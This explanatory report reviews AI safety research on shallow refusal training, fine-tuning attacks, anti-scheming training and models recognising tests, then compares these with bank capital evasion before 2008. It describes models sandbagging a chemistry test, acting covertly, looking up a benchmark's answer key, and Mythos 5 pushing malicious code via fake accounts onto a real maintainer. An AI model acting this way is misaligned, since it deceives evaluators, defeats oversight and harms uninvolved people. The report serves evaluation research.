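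The measured loss in performance was small. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its results on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, with some improving. But O'Regan warns that tighter constraints on the whole answer would sacrifice some capabilities. Young also predicts a loss, because a deeper effect requires a larger total departure from the original model. The measurements come from one small model from 2023, so they don't establish how large the loss would be in a current product.

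The other remedy leaves safety training shallow but protects its effect on the first few tokens. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and this can undo the safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Fine-tuning on harmless data, in this case summaries of conversations, also raised the rate, to 23.4%.

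The researchers then added a constraint that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later ones. With it, the rates were 4.6% after the harmful examples and 3.2% after the summaries. The model learned to summarise almost as well as without the constraint. Its accuracy in school mathematics, though, reached only 37.4%, against 41.7% without the constraint, while Gemma lost no accuracy. The constraint also works only where the provider controls the fine-tuning, because somebody who downloads a model can leave it out.

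### Harm that begins later in the answer

The recovery examples contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how far the protection extends. When an answer already contained 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. The same model without recovery training refused in at most 1.3% of cases. The training still helped, but much less than near the start of an answer. Zhang and colleagues expect an arms race in which developers train to a certain depth and attackers go past it.

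They also found that the models' internal activity still indicated whether a conversation was harmful. Partway through an answer, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at that point. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. Used as a safeguard, it stopped nearly all harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens in. Rodríguez and colleagues found something similar in models with tools.

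Young recommends that evaluators measure how often a model recovers at several points in a harmful answer, as well as how often it refuses at the start. These measurements would still miss a weakness that Lyu and colleagues found. A model can write a long refusal and then turn to harmful content if a short harmful passage enters the answer later. This happened more than 75% of the time with chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2.

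Training a model to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer only partly helped it recover from harmful text later on. A Llama 2 model with this training gave harmful answers in 4% to 21% of cases when the harmful text came first, and in 18% to 34% when it came after part of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues then trained the model to recover at points throughout a refusal. This cut the rate after a partial refusal to 3% to 6% but did not improve the rate at the start, which was 7% to 21%. Each method worked best on the kind of failure in its training examples, much as honeypot training did with Claude. Lyu and colleagues call depth a helpful but incomplete goal.

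Refusal can also be concentrated in a few of a model's internal components. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse by three methods: imitating sample answers, imitating answers that include written reasoning, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. The method changed how the models computed a refusal, but none produced all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of other abilities, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

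The results for Gemma 2 show that counting how often a model refuses harmful requests can miss how often it refuses harmless ones. After training on pairs, the model gave harmful answers to 3.4% of 2,000 manipulative requests, compared with 38.6% after training with written reasoning. But the model trained on pairs also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the one trained with written reasoning refused 0.8%.

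Some newer methods have a model reason about a request before it answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that D then stays high throughout answers to harmful requests and low on general ones, unlike the 2024 pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model that assesses a request, commits to a decision and then replies. It reports that D is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades during the reply. The researchers count this as an advantage because the model no longer commits itself with its first word. But when they overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. Training had made the reply more resistant, but it still depended on the earlier decision.

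## Anti-scheming training and models that recognise tests

In September 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), which describes an attempt to train two models not to act in secret. On held-out evaluations the training worked far better than Anthropic's honeypot training had with Claude. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers could not say how much of the improvement depended on this.

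### Training two models not to act covertly

An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its developers do not share. Such a system would try to hide its scheming, so Schoen and colleagues measured what they call covert action, which is easier to observe, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 is taking a chemistry test when it finds a document stating that models scoring above 50% will not be deployed. Its written reasoning shows it deciding to get some answers wrong.

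The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about a set of written principles before it acts. Here the principles prohibited covert action and deception, and required the model to tell people when its instructions conflicted. The researchers first collected responses that a model had written with the principles in its prompt, then removed the principles and fine-tuned on the remaining text. Anthropic's researchers did much the same when they deleted the extra instructions from their honeypot data. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a grader that could consult the principles.

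Across 26 held-out evaluations containing more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. The rate for a smaller model, o4-mini, fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. The researchers had chosen evaluations that were very different from the training scenarios, so a habit limited to those scenarios could not easily explain the result.

Both models write out their reasoning before they act, and they often wrote that they were probably being evaluated. The researchers edited this reasoning to test whether such remarks affected the models' behaviour. According to the summary in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced it. The training had also made the models more aware of their situation, and Schoen and colleagues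 concluded that they could not rule out this awareness as a partial cause of the improvement.

A rough calculation shows how much test awareness it would take to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that the trained o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that its overall rate of covert action in tests is 0.4%. If it recognises half of the tests, its rate in the other half is 0.8%. If it recognises 90%, its rate in the rest is 4%. It would have to recognise about 97% for its rate in the rest to reach 13%, the rate before training, which would mean that the training had only improved recognition. Moderate awareness would therefore leave most of the improvement unexplained.

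A 97% recognition rate is high but not absurd. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, and they correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. This does not prove that the model acts on the distinction. But counting the remarks in o3's reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognised a test, and the calculation requires the total, including any tests it recognised without saying so.

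### Whether recognition improves behaviour

Researchers can study the effect of test awareness by editing a model's reasoning or by steering the model. To steer it, they find a pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test, then add or subtract that pattern while the model works. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several models and found that the effect differed in size and direction. When they suppressed awareness in Qwen3, it carried out harmful tasks 41.8% of the time instead of 20.1%. When they increased awareness in QwQ, an earlier model from the same developer, its rate of carrying out harmful tasks rose from 36.2% to 56.3%.

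The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may explain why. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning about a user who is testing the model's boundaries. On one set of requests, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its ability was being tested, depending on how the researchers had steered it. A model that believes it is being tested on following instructions has a reason to comply, and an evaluator who only counts mentions of testing will group this belief with the opposite one, that the user is testing the model's boundaries.

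Another weakness of steering as evidence is that it assumes the intervention changes behaviour by changing awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identified neurons involved in both evaluation awareness and refusal. If the two share a mechanism, steering could alter refusal directly, without changing whether the model believes it is in a test.

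*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach and colleagues, 2026) studies the general knowledge of evaluations that models acquire in training. Its main finding, as reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), is that such knowledge may make a model score as safer even when the model never mentions being tested. This adds to the doubt about the perfect blackmail scores of newer Claude models, because a general idea of how honeypots work might be enough to produce such scores even if a model had never read about that scenario.

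Aranguri and Bloom (2026), of the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, compared models by how often they mention being tested. Mentioning a test often but not always went with safer behaviour. Bharadwaj, summarising the work, notes that newer models with downloadable weights mention testing more often and that this inflates their measured safety. The comparison included two versions of the OLMo model with the same original training, the later of which had trained for longer. Such a pair is useful because ordinary model releases differ in many ways, so a change in the safety score has many possible causes.

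Knecht and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. Donnelly and colleagues report that when Knecht's team inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of several open-weight models, the answers changed slightly at most. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, by an independent researcher, reports that an earlier experiment with 16,000 runs had suggested a 22-point effect of stated awareness in one Qwen model, but that the effect vanished in a fresh sample. The same researcher's *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, based on 32,000 runs of six models, found that features of the prompt predicted changes in refusal better than statements in the reasoning did.

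These results conflict less than they appear to. Knecht and colleagues edited what the model had written. If a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, deleting the sentence would leave the recognition in place, and its behaviour would probably change little. Their result is therefore evidence against stated awareness as a cause of good behaviour in the models they used, but it is little evidence about recognition that a model does not write down. It also does not overturn the anti-scheming study, in which similar edits changed how OpenAI's models behaved.

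### Recognition that a model does not mention

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open-weight models' internal recognition of tests with what their responses revealed. The internal measure used probes built from differences in a model's internal activity across 16 pairs of prompts, which varied whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". Given one prompt from a real conversation and one from an honesty test, the best probe in each model ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 then scored 3,000 responses per model to the honesty test for signs that the model recognised the test. At least 93.9% of every model's responses showed none.

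The two measures were barely correlated across individual prompts. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any layer of the six models, and in four of them, probes pointing in random directions did about as well.

The correlation of 0.19 makes the disagreement look a little larger than it is. Only about 5% of responses contain any sign of awareness, so the rank correlation could have reached only about 0.39, even if all of those responses had come from the prompts with the strongest internal signal. But this limit doesn't affect the comparison with random directions, which makes a strong link unlikely. Heidari and colleagues also found that steering along the internal direction made models mention testing more often, so the internal signal and these mentions are connected, even though they don't rise and fall together in ordinary use.

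Figures for Claude show the same gap. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues report that the share of evaluations the model identified when asked rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of cases in which the model brought up testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

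Anthropic has also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the descriptions contained signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check the descriptions against what a model believes, but it would be hard to explain these signs as noise when they are so much rarer in real use.

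Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether a model's behaviour can depend on recognising a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. They used models deliberately trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in real use, then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that such a gap can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing, but not how common such gaps are.

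Looking inside the model is the obvious remedy, and Donnelly and colleagues tried it under conditions meant to be easy. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign showed the researchers which prompts the model had classified as tests. They then applied ten probes and two other kinds of tool to the model's internal activity before the sign appeared, but no method consistently beat chance.

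This contradicts the earlier probe results less than it seems to. Test prompts differ from ordinary ones in style and subject, so telling them apart is easier than telling whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. The section sign was also an imperfect label. The model printed it in nearly every answer to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of runs of the agentic misalignment tests, the family that includes the blackmail scenario. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised this only to 0.4%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about honeypots, though it is informative about exam questions.

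Some evidence on honeypots is more encouraging. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mentioned testing in agentic misalignment scenarios. Whether a model mentioned it depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions that asked a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated test awareness even in capable models. Evaluators may therefore be able to reduce the problem by designing better tasks, without access to a model's internals.

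### An evaluator that declined to give an assessment

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, it gave Apollo Research early versions to examine for misalignment. Apollo declined to give an assessment. According to Heidari and colleagues' description of page 118 of Anthropic's system card for the model, the model's output identified the situation as a test so often that Apollo considered its own tests unreliable.

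The refusal is at odds with other figures for the same model. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned testing only 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's own measure of stated awareness had improved since Opus 4.5. The evaluations used different versions of the model and different tests, which probably explains the discrepancy. Apollo builds tests to catch scheming, and a model may recognise those more easily than the routine work in other evaluations. The rate of stated awareness depends on both the model and the test, so a low figure from one evaluator does not show that another evaluator's results are reliable.

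Anthropic did not treat its improved figure as reassuring. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the card, quotes the company's warning that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use without saying so. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of the card, objects that Anthropic reported Apollo's failure to get meaningful results as a procedural footnote when it should have caused alarm. The objection seems fair, because Apollo's decision removed one of the few checks that Anthropic had not run itself, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The decision was not, however, evidence that the model was misaligned.

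Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with awareness of being tested, whether the model states it or not. It gives the steering of Claude Mythos Preview during alignment tests as an example. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of research on model internals, reports that earlier work steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the pattern for evaluation awareness, which raised the model's misalignment score from 0% to 8%. The original 0% was clearly too low, but 8% is not necessarily the rate in real use because steering may affect refusal directly.

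### Measuring the gap between tests and use

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to quantify the gap. They begin with an incident involving Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model noticed that a question was oddly specific, guessed which benchmark it came from, found the answer key and used it. Being in a test had changed what the model did. Their definition depends only on this change in behaviour, so it leaves aside what a model is aware of.

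Take some behaviour that evaluators can score from 0 to 1, such as whether a model acts covertly. Let P_T be the average score when the model meets a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D the average when it meets the same tasks in contexts like ordinary use. A context includes the wording of the instructions, the tools on offer and any other cue to the setting. The Evaluation Differential is

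ED = P_T − P_D

A value of zero means the model behaves the same way in both contexts. If the behaviour is harmful, a negative value means the test makes the model look safer than it is. The scoring must be the same in both, or the difference may come from the scorer.

No average over the two kinds of context can reveal ED. To prove it, Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine an evaluation in which half the contexts are test-like and half are like ordinary use, and two models that take it:

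- Model A scores 1 in every test-like context and 0 in every other. Its average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and its ED is 1 − 0 = 1.
- Model B scores ½ everywhere. Its average is also ½, and its ED is ½ − ½ = 0.

The averages are identical but the differentials differ, so nobody can calculate the differential from the average. More runs would make the average more precise, but there would still be one equation with two unknowns. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording results for the two kinds of context separately, but most safety tests include only one kind. They report P_T alone, which puts no limit on P_D.

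In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in real use. The test result appears to support the claim with room to spare. Now suppose other evidence, such as experiments that suppress awareness, indicates that ED is about −0.20. Then

P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

The model schemes in 25% of real cases, so the claim is false. A claim that harmful behaviour stays below some threshold fails whenever ED is less than P_T minus the threshold, which here is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. A gap of just over five percentage points would have been enough to make the claim false. An evaluation that mixed the two contexts equally would have given a scheming rate of 15%, the same as for a model that schemes 15% of the time in both.

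The −0.20 is an illustrative assumption, and the real figure is hard to measure because doing so requires contexts that a model treats as ordinary use. If the model recognises those as tests too, it will behave well in both settings and the measured ED will be close to zero, as it would be if the model really behaved just as well in ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, made some progress by building test scenarios that closely resemble real deployment. The models did not reliably distinguish these scenarios from real deployment data, although some could tell evaluation from deployment when prompted. Other tests may have no ordinary counterpart. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention scenarios written specially to provoke misconduct, a description that fits the blackmail honeypot well, and say that the differential stays undetermined in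 such cases.

The paper still treats tests as evidence. If a model blackmails someone in a test, it can blackmail, whatever it thought was going on. Tests give weaker support for claims about how often it would do so, although knowing whether the behaviour is more or less common in tests than in deployment still gives a bound. Claims that a model rarely does something it could suppress while being watched are the most at risk. Deception and deliberate underperformance are the clearest cases, and the anti-scheming study measured both. The paper also proposes an audit procedure, TRACE, for restricting claims in this way.

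### The attack on a software maintainer

An incident in July 2026 doesn't fit the pattern this evidence might suggest, that a model behaves worse when it thinks its actions are real. UK AISI was testing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

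UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but no harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that it did not attack only because it believed its targets were simulated.

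Perhaps the model did not have this in mind while it was attacking. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model's answer to a separate question does not show what it recognised during the original task. But more likely, the belief in a simulation influenced the model's actions less than its reasoning suggested, and the model was inclined to finish the exercise and produced a justification for doing so. Anthropic described similar behaviour in its review of other cybersecurity incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

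After this incident, a developer whose model misbehaves in a simulation can't excuse it by replying that the model knew nobody would get hurt, even if the model's reasoning includes that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers, and they recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They add that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads the reasoning may accept them.

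The incident also limits what evaluators can expect from more realistic tests. These should reveal misconduct that a model suppresses when it recognises a safety test. They may make no difference when a model is focused on a test of its abilities and pays little attention to whether the victim is real. QwQ complied with more harmful requests when its awareness of being tested was increased, which suggests that believing it is in a test can even make a model behave worse.

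Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The same question remained open a year earlier, when OpenAI's trained models took fewer covert actions and showed more awareness of being tested.

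## Risk kept outside the measured balance sheet before 2008

A bank knows the rules for its capital ratio and the dates on which it reports, whereas an AI model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in one. Before the 2008 crisis, many banks placed assets in separate entities and guaranteed them, which left the banks with most of the risk but required them to hold little or no capital against it. The investment bank Lehman Brothers took assets off its books for about a week around the end of each quarter. From 2007, new international rules also let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and banks produced lower estimates when those estimates determined how much capital they needed.

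### A guarantee that needed a tenth of the capital

A conduit is a company that a bank or other sponsor sets up to buy and hold financial assets, such as mortgages, business loans and securities backed by them. Most of the assets took three to five years to mature. Conduits paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The main buyers were money market funds, which invest in very safe short-term debt. Conduits repaid maturing paper by selling new paper.

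*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) uses data on nearly every conduit from 2001 to 2009. Investors held $650 billion of the conduits' asset-backed commercial paper at the start of 2004. By July 2007 this had doubled to $1.3 trillion, more than the market for US Treasury bills. Commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it.

Investors treated the paper as safe because the sponsor almost always guaranteed it. Under a credit guarantee, the sponsor had to repay maturing paper whatever had happened to the conduit's assets. Regulators treated this like owning the assets and required the same capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the sponsor had to repay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed this covered a temporary shortage of buyers for new paper but not bad loans, so at first they required no capital for it.

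Banks defined default in a way that made this distinction almost meaningless. An asset typically counted as in default only after a rating agency had downgraded it below investment grade (the boundary between safer and riskier debt) or late payments had passed a set threshold. Both usually took longer than the paper took to mature. An investor who heard bad news could therefore stop buying new paper and be repaid in full for the old, with the bank's help if necessary, before the assets were officially in default.

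The saving in capital was large. Under the rules then in force, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and an ordinary business loan had a risk weight of 100%. For $100 of loans on its own books, it needed

$100 × 100% × 8% = $8

In July 2004 US regulators settled on a conversion factor of 10% for liquidity guarantees, which meant that a bank counted only a tenth of the amount it had guaranteed. For the same loans in a conduit, it needed

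$100 × 10% × 100% × 8% = $0.80

The last column of the table shows what remains of the required capital if the loans lose $5 and the bank bears the whole loss.

| How the bank holds $100 of loans | Share counted | Capital required | Left after a $5 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 100% | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 US rule and in most of Europe | 0% | $0 | −$5.00 |
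| The same, under the 2004 US rule | 10% | $0.80 | −$4.20 |
| The same, under the standardised version of the later Basel II rules | 20% | $1.60 | −$3.40 |

If the result is negative, the bank has to use capital meant to protect it against losses on its other assets. Under the 2004 rule, $8 of capital could support either $100 of loans on the bank's books or $1,000 of the same loans in a conduit. In practice the requirement was rarely zero even before 2004, because most conduits also had a small credit guarantee covering 5% to 10% of their assets.

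### Whether the capital rules were the motive

Banks might have had other reasons to set up conduits, so Acharya and colleagues estimated whether conduits would have been profitable without the capital saving. If shareholders expect a return five percentage points higher than lenders do, funding 8% of the assets with shareholders' money costs an extra 8% × 5%, or 0.4% of the assets each year. Conduits seem to have earned their sponsors about 0.1% a year, so with full capital they would have lost about 0.3%. The earnings estimate comes from only two banks, because few reported their conduit income separately, but actual earnings would have to be four times as high for conduits to break even.

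The timing also suggests that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar entities, American accounting authorities moved to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, and the market stopped growing. It began growing rapidly again in late 2004, after bank regulators ruled that these assets would stay out of the capital calculation even if they returned to the accounts. Commercial paper from commercial banks' conduits with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, while paper from mortgage lenders and other sponsors with looser capital rules showed no such increase. In Spain and Portugal, where supervisors required full capital for conduits, banks sponsored none.

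American banks also had to meet a leverage requirement, and removing assets from the balance sheet helped with that too. Under the new accounting rules, a bank could do this by selling a conduit's "expected loss" to an outsider. The expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Because defaults had been rare, it came to only about 0.1% of a conduit's assets, and the bank still bore the risk of a much larger loss. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet, although its conduits had issued about $93 billion of paper.

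Acharya and colleagues then compared 126 large American and European banks. Those with less equity relative to total assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees. They did not issue more with credit guarantees, which exposed them to almost the same risk but saved no capital. This difference is hard to explain if weaker banks simply liked conduits as investments. The official capital ratio was a much weaker predictor of conduit use, as one would expect if the conduits were raising it.

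### Who paid when investors left

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the main US interbank rate jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

Very few of those investors lost money. Every holder of paper with a credit or liquidity guarantee was repaid in full, and conduits accounting for only 2.5% of all paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Nobody has published the losses on the underlying assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5% and 15%. At those rates, sponsors would have lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors between $2 billion and $5 billion. Commercial banks' conduits accounted for about $52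 billion to $154 billion of the sponsors' losses. One large sponsor, State Street, reported a loss equivalent to about 23% of its conduit assets, so the 15% rate is not extreme.

The danger to a bank depended on how large its conduits were relative to the bank itself. To hold its conduits' assets directly, Citigroup would have needed an extra $7.4 billion of capital, or 8% of what it had. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and had sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper. It would have needed another $1 billion, or about 80% of its capital. Sachsen could not honour its guarantees and became the first bank to need a bailout, eight days after the run began. Even the extra $1 billion might not have saved it. Acharya and colleagues argue that a full capital requirement would have helped mainly by discouraging banks from setting up conduits.

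Two arrangements, covering only a quarter of the market, did transfer risk to investors. The first was a weaker guarantee that let the conduit delay repayment, usually for up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before repayment was due. Conduits accounting for 7.4% of the paper with this guarantee failed to repay investors. The second was the structured investment vehicle, which also sold longer-term debt without a guarantee. These vehicles defaulted on 16.6% of their paper. The estimate of sponsors' losses may be slightly too high, because it leaves out what the holders of that longer-term debt lost.

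Conduits were only one use of securitisation, which turns loans into securities that investors can buy. If a bank sells loans outright and makes no promise to take them back, it has good reason to hold less capital. To tell whether a bank has really passed on the risk, a supervisor has to work out who would pay if the assets failed. For most conduits, a supervisor could already have found this out in 2004 by reading the contracts.

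### Fifty billion dollars off the books for a week

Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes how Lehman used a transaction it called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter.

Investment banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back on a set date, often a few days later. A repo is a loan with the securities as collateral, so the securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it owes appears as a debt. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, a larger margin than lenders usually wanted, and used that margin to justify recording the transaction as a sale. Lehman could not find an American law firm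 to support this treatment, so it relied on a London firm's opinion under English law and sent American securities through its London subsidiary.

Suppose a firm has $320 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity, so its leverage is 16. It raises $40 billion through Repo 105 (we ignore the extra 5% of collateral here).

1. Securities worth $40 billion leave the balance sheet and $40 billion of cash comes in. Assets stay at $320 billion.
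2. The firm uses the cash to repay other debts. Assets fall to $280 billion and leverage to 14, the figure it reports at the end of the quarter.
3. A few days later, the firm borrows $40 billion and buys the securities back. Leverage returns to 16.

With an ordinary repo, the firm would have kept the securities on its books, so assets would have risen to $360 billion in the first step and returned to $320 billion in the second. Reported leverage would have stayed at 16.

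Lehman reported net leverage, which excludes some low-risk assets, such as certain loans backed by collateral.

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 transactions | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually considered a change of 0.1 in the net leverage ratio material, and Repo 105 changed it by 1.7 to 1.9. Without Repo 105, the ratio would still have fallen by 3.9 over the six months, almost as much as the 4.0 that Lehman reported, so Repo 105 mainly misstated the level of leverage at each date rather than its decline.

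Repo 105 transactions cost more than ordinary repos, even though Lehman could have used the same securities with largely the same lenders, so it cannot have used them to get cheap funding. When one manager needed to remove another $2 billion from the balance sheet before a quarter-end, he wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Lehman had used Repo 105 since about 2001 but expanded it after investors began pressing investment banks to reduce leverage in mid-2007. It could not sell many of its property assets without large losses.

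The practice mainly concealed debt. Lehman had to buy the securities back within days, but its accounts left out the tens of billions of dollars it owed. One former executive told Valukas that the practice was irrelevant to investors because most of the securities were easy to sell. Analysts at the rating agencies Fitch and Standard & Poor's said they would have cared anyway.

Repo 105 misled people who read Lehman's accounts. The accounts stated that Lehman treated repos as borrowing and did not mention that Repo 105 was an exception. In May and June 2008, Lehman argued against a downgrade by telling all three main rating agencies that its leverage was falling, again without mentioning Repo 105.

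The link to a supervisory standard is much weaker. Net leverage was a measure Lehman had designed to resemble one used by Standard & Poor's, and was not a legal minimum. Lehman's main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did not know about Repo 105. An SEC official told Valukas that its monitors put little weight on leverage figures and would not have taken the volumes as a sign of serious trouble. Timothy Geithner, who had led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that Repo 105 would have been "a huge issue" at a bank the New York Fed supervised. Lehman is therefore a better example of how much a measure can change when its date is known in advance than of a firm passing a regulator's test.

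Window dressing means improving a balance sheet just for the reporting date. The New York Fed's general counsel knew that firms did this at the end of months and quarters, though he did not recall it as an issue with Lehman. Another New York Fed official thought that Repo 105 went beyond what supervisors normally accepted. Measuring a daily average would reduce the benefit of window dressing. If a firm removes $50 billion for nine days of a 90-day quarter, its quarter-end assets fall by $50 billion but its average assets fall by only $5 billion. To lower the average by $50 billion, it would have to keep the assets off its books and pay the extra cost for the whole quarter.

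### Lower estimates where they set the capital

Under the earlier rules, every loan in a broad category had the same risk weight. A bank therefore needed as much capital for a loan to a strong company as for one to a weak company, although the weak company would pay more interest. Basel II, which reached Germany in 2007, let banks replace these fixed weights with estimates from their own models, including the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A supervisor had to approve each model, and many banks had more than 100, with thousands of adjustable values in total.

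Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested the estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Two banks lending to the same company in the same year were therefore estimating the same probability, but one bank's estimate might already determine its capital requirement while the other's did not yet.

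Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where those estimates determined capital. If a bank whose capital did not yet depend on its estimate gave a typical company a 0.38% chance of default, a bank already under the new system would put it at around 0.27% to 0.30%. This reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. The loans were no safer, with similar or higher losses. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required banks to hold €34.7 billion more capital for loans under the new system, an increase of 76%. The data run to 2012, so they mostly show what happened during and after the crisis, not what caused it.

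The estimates were too low, and more so where the bank gained from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not easily explain. The difference was larger at banks short of capital. Underestimation was also worse for companies with a low probability of default, for which a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Across their portfolios, banks charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

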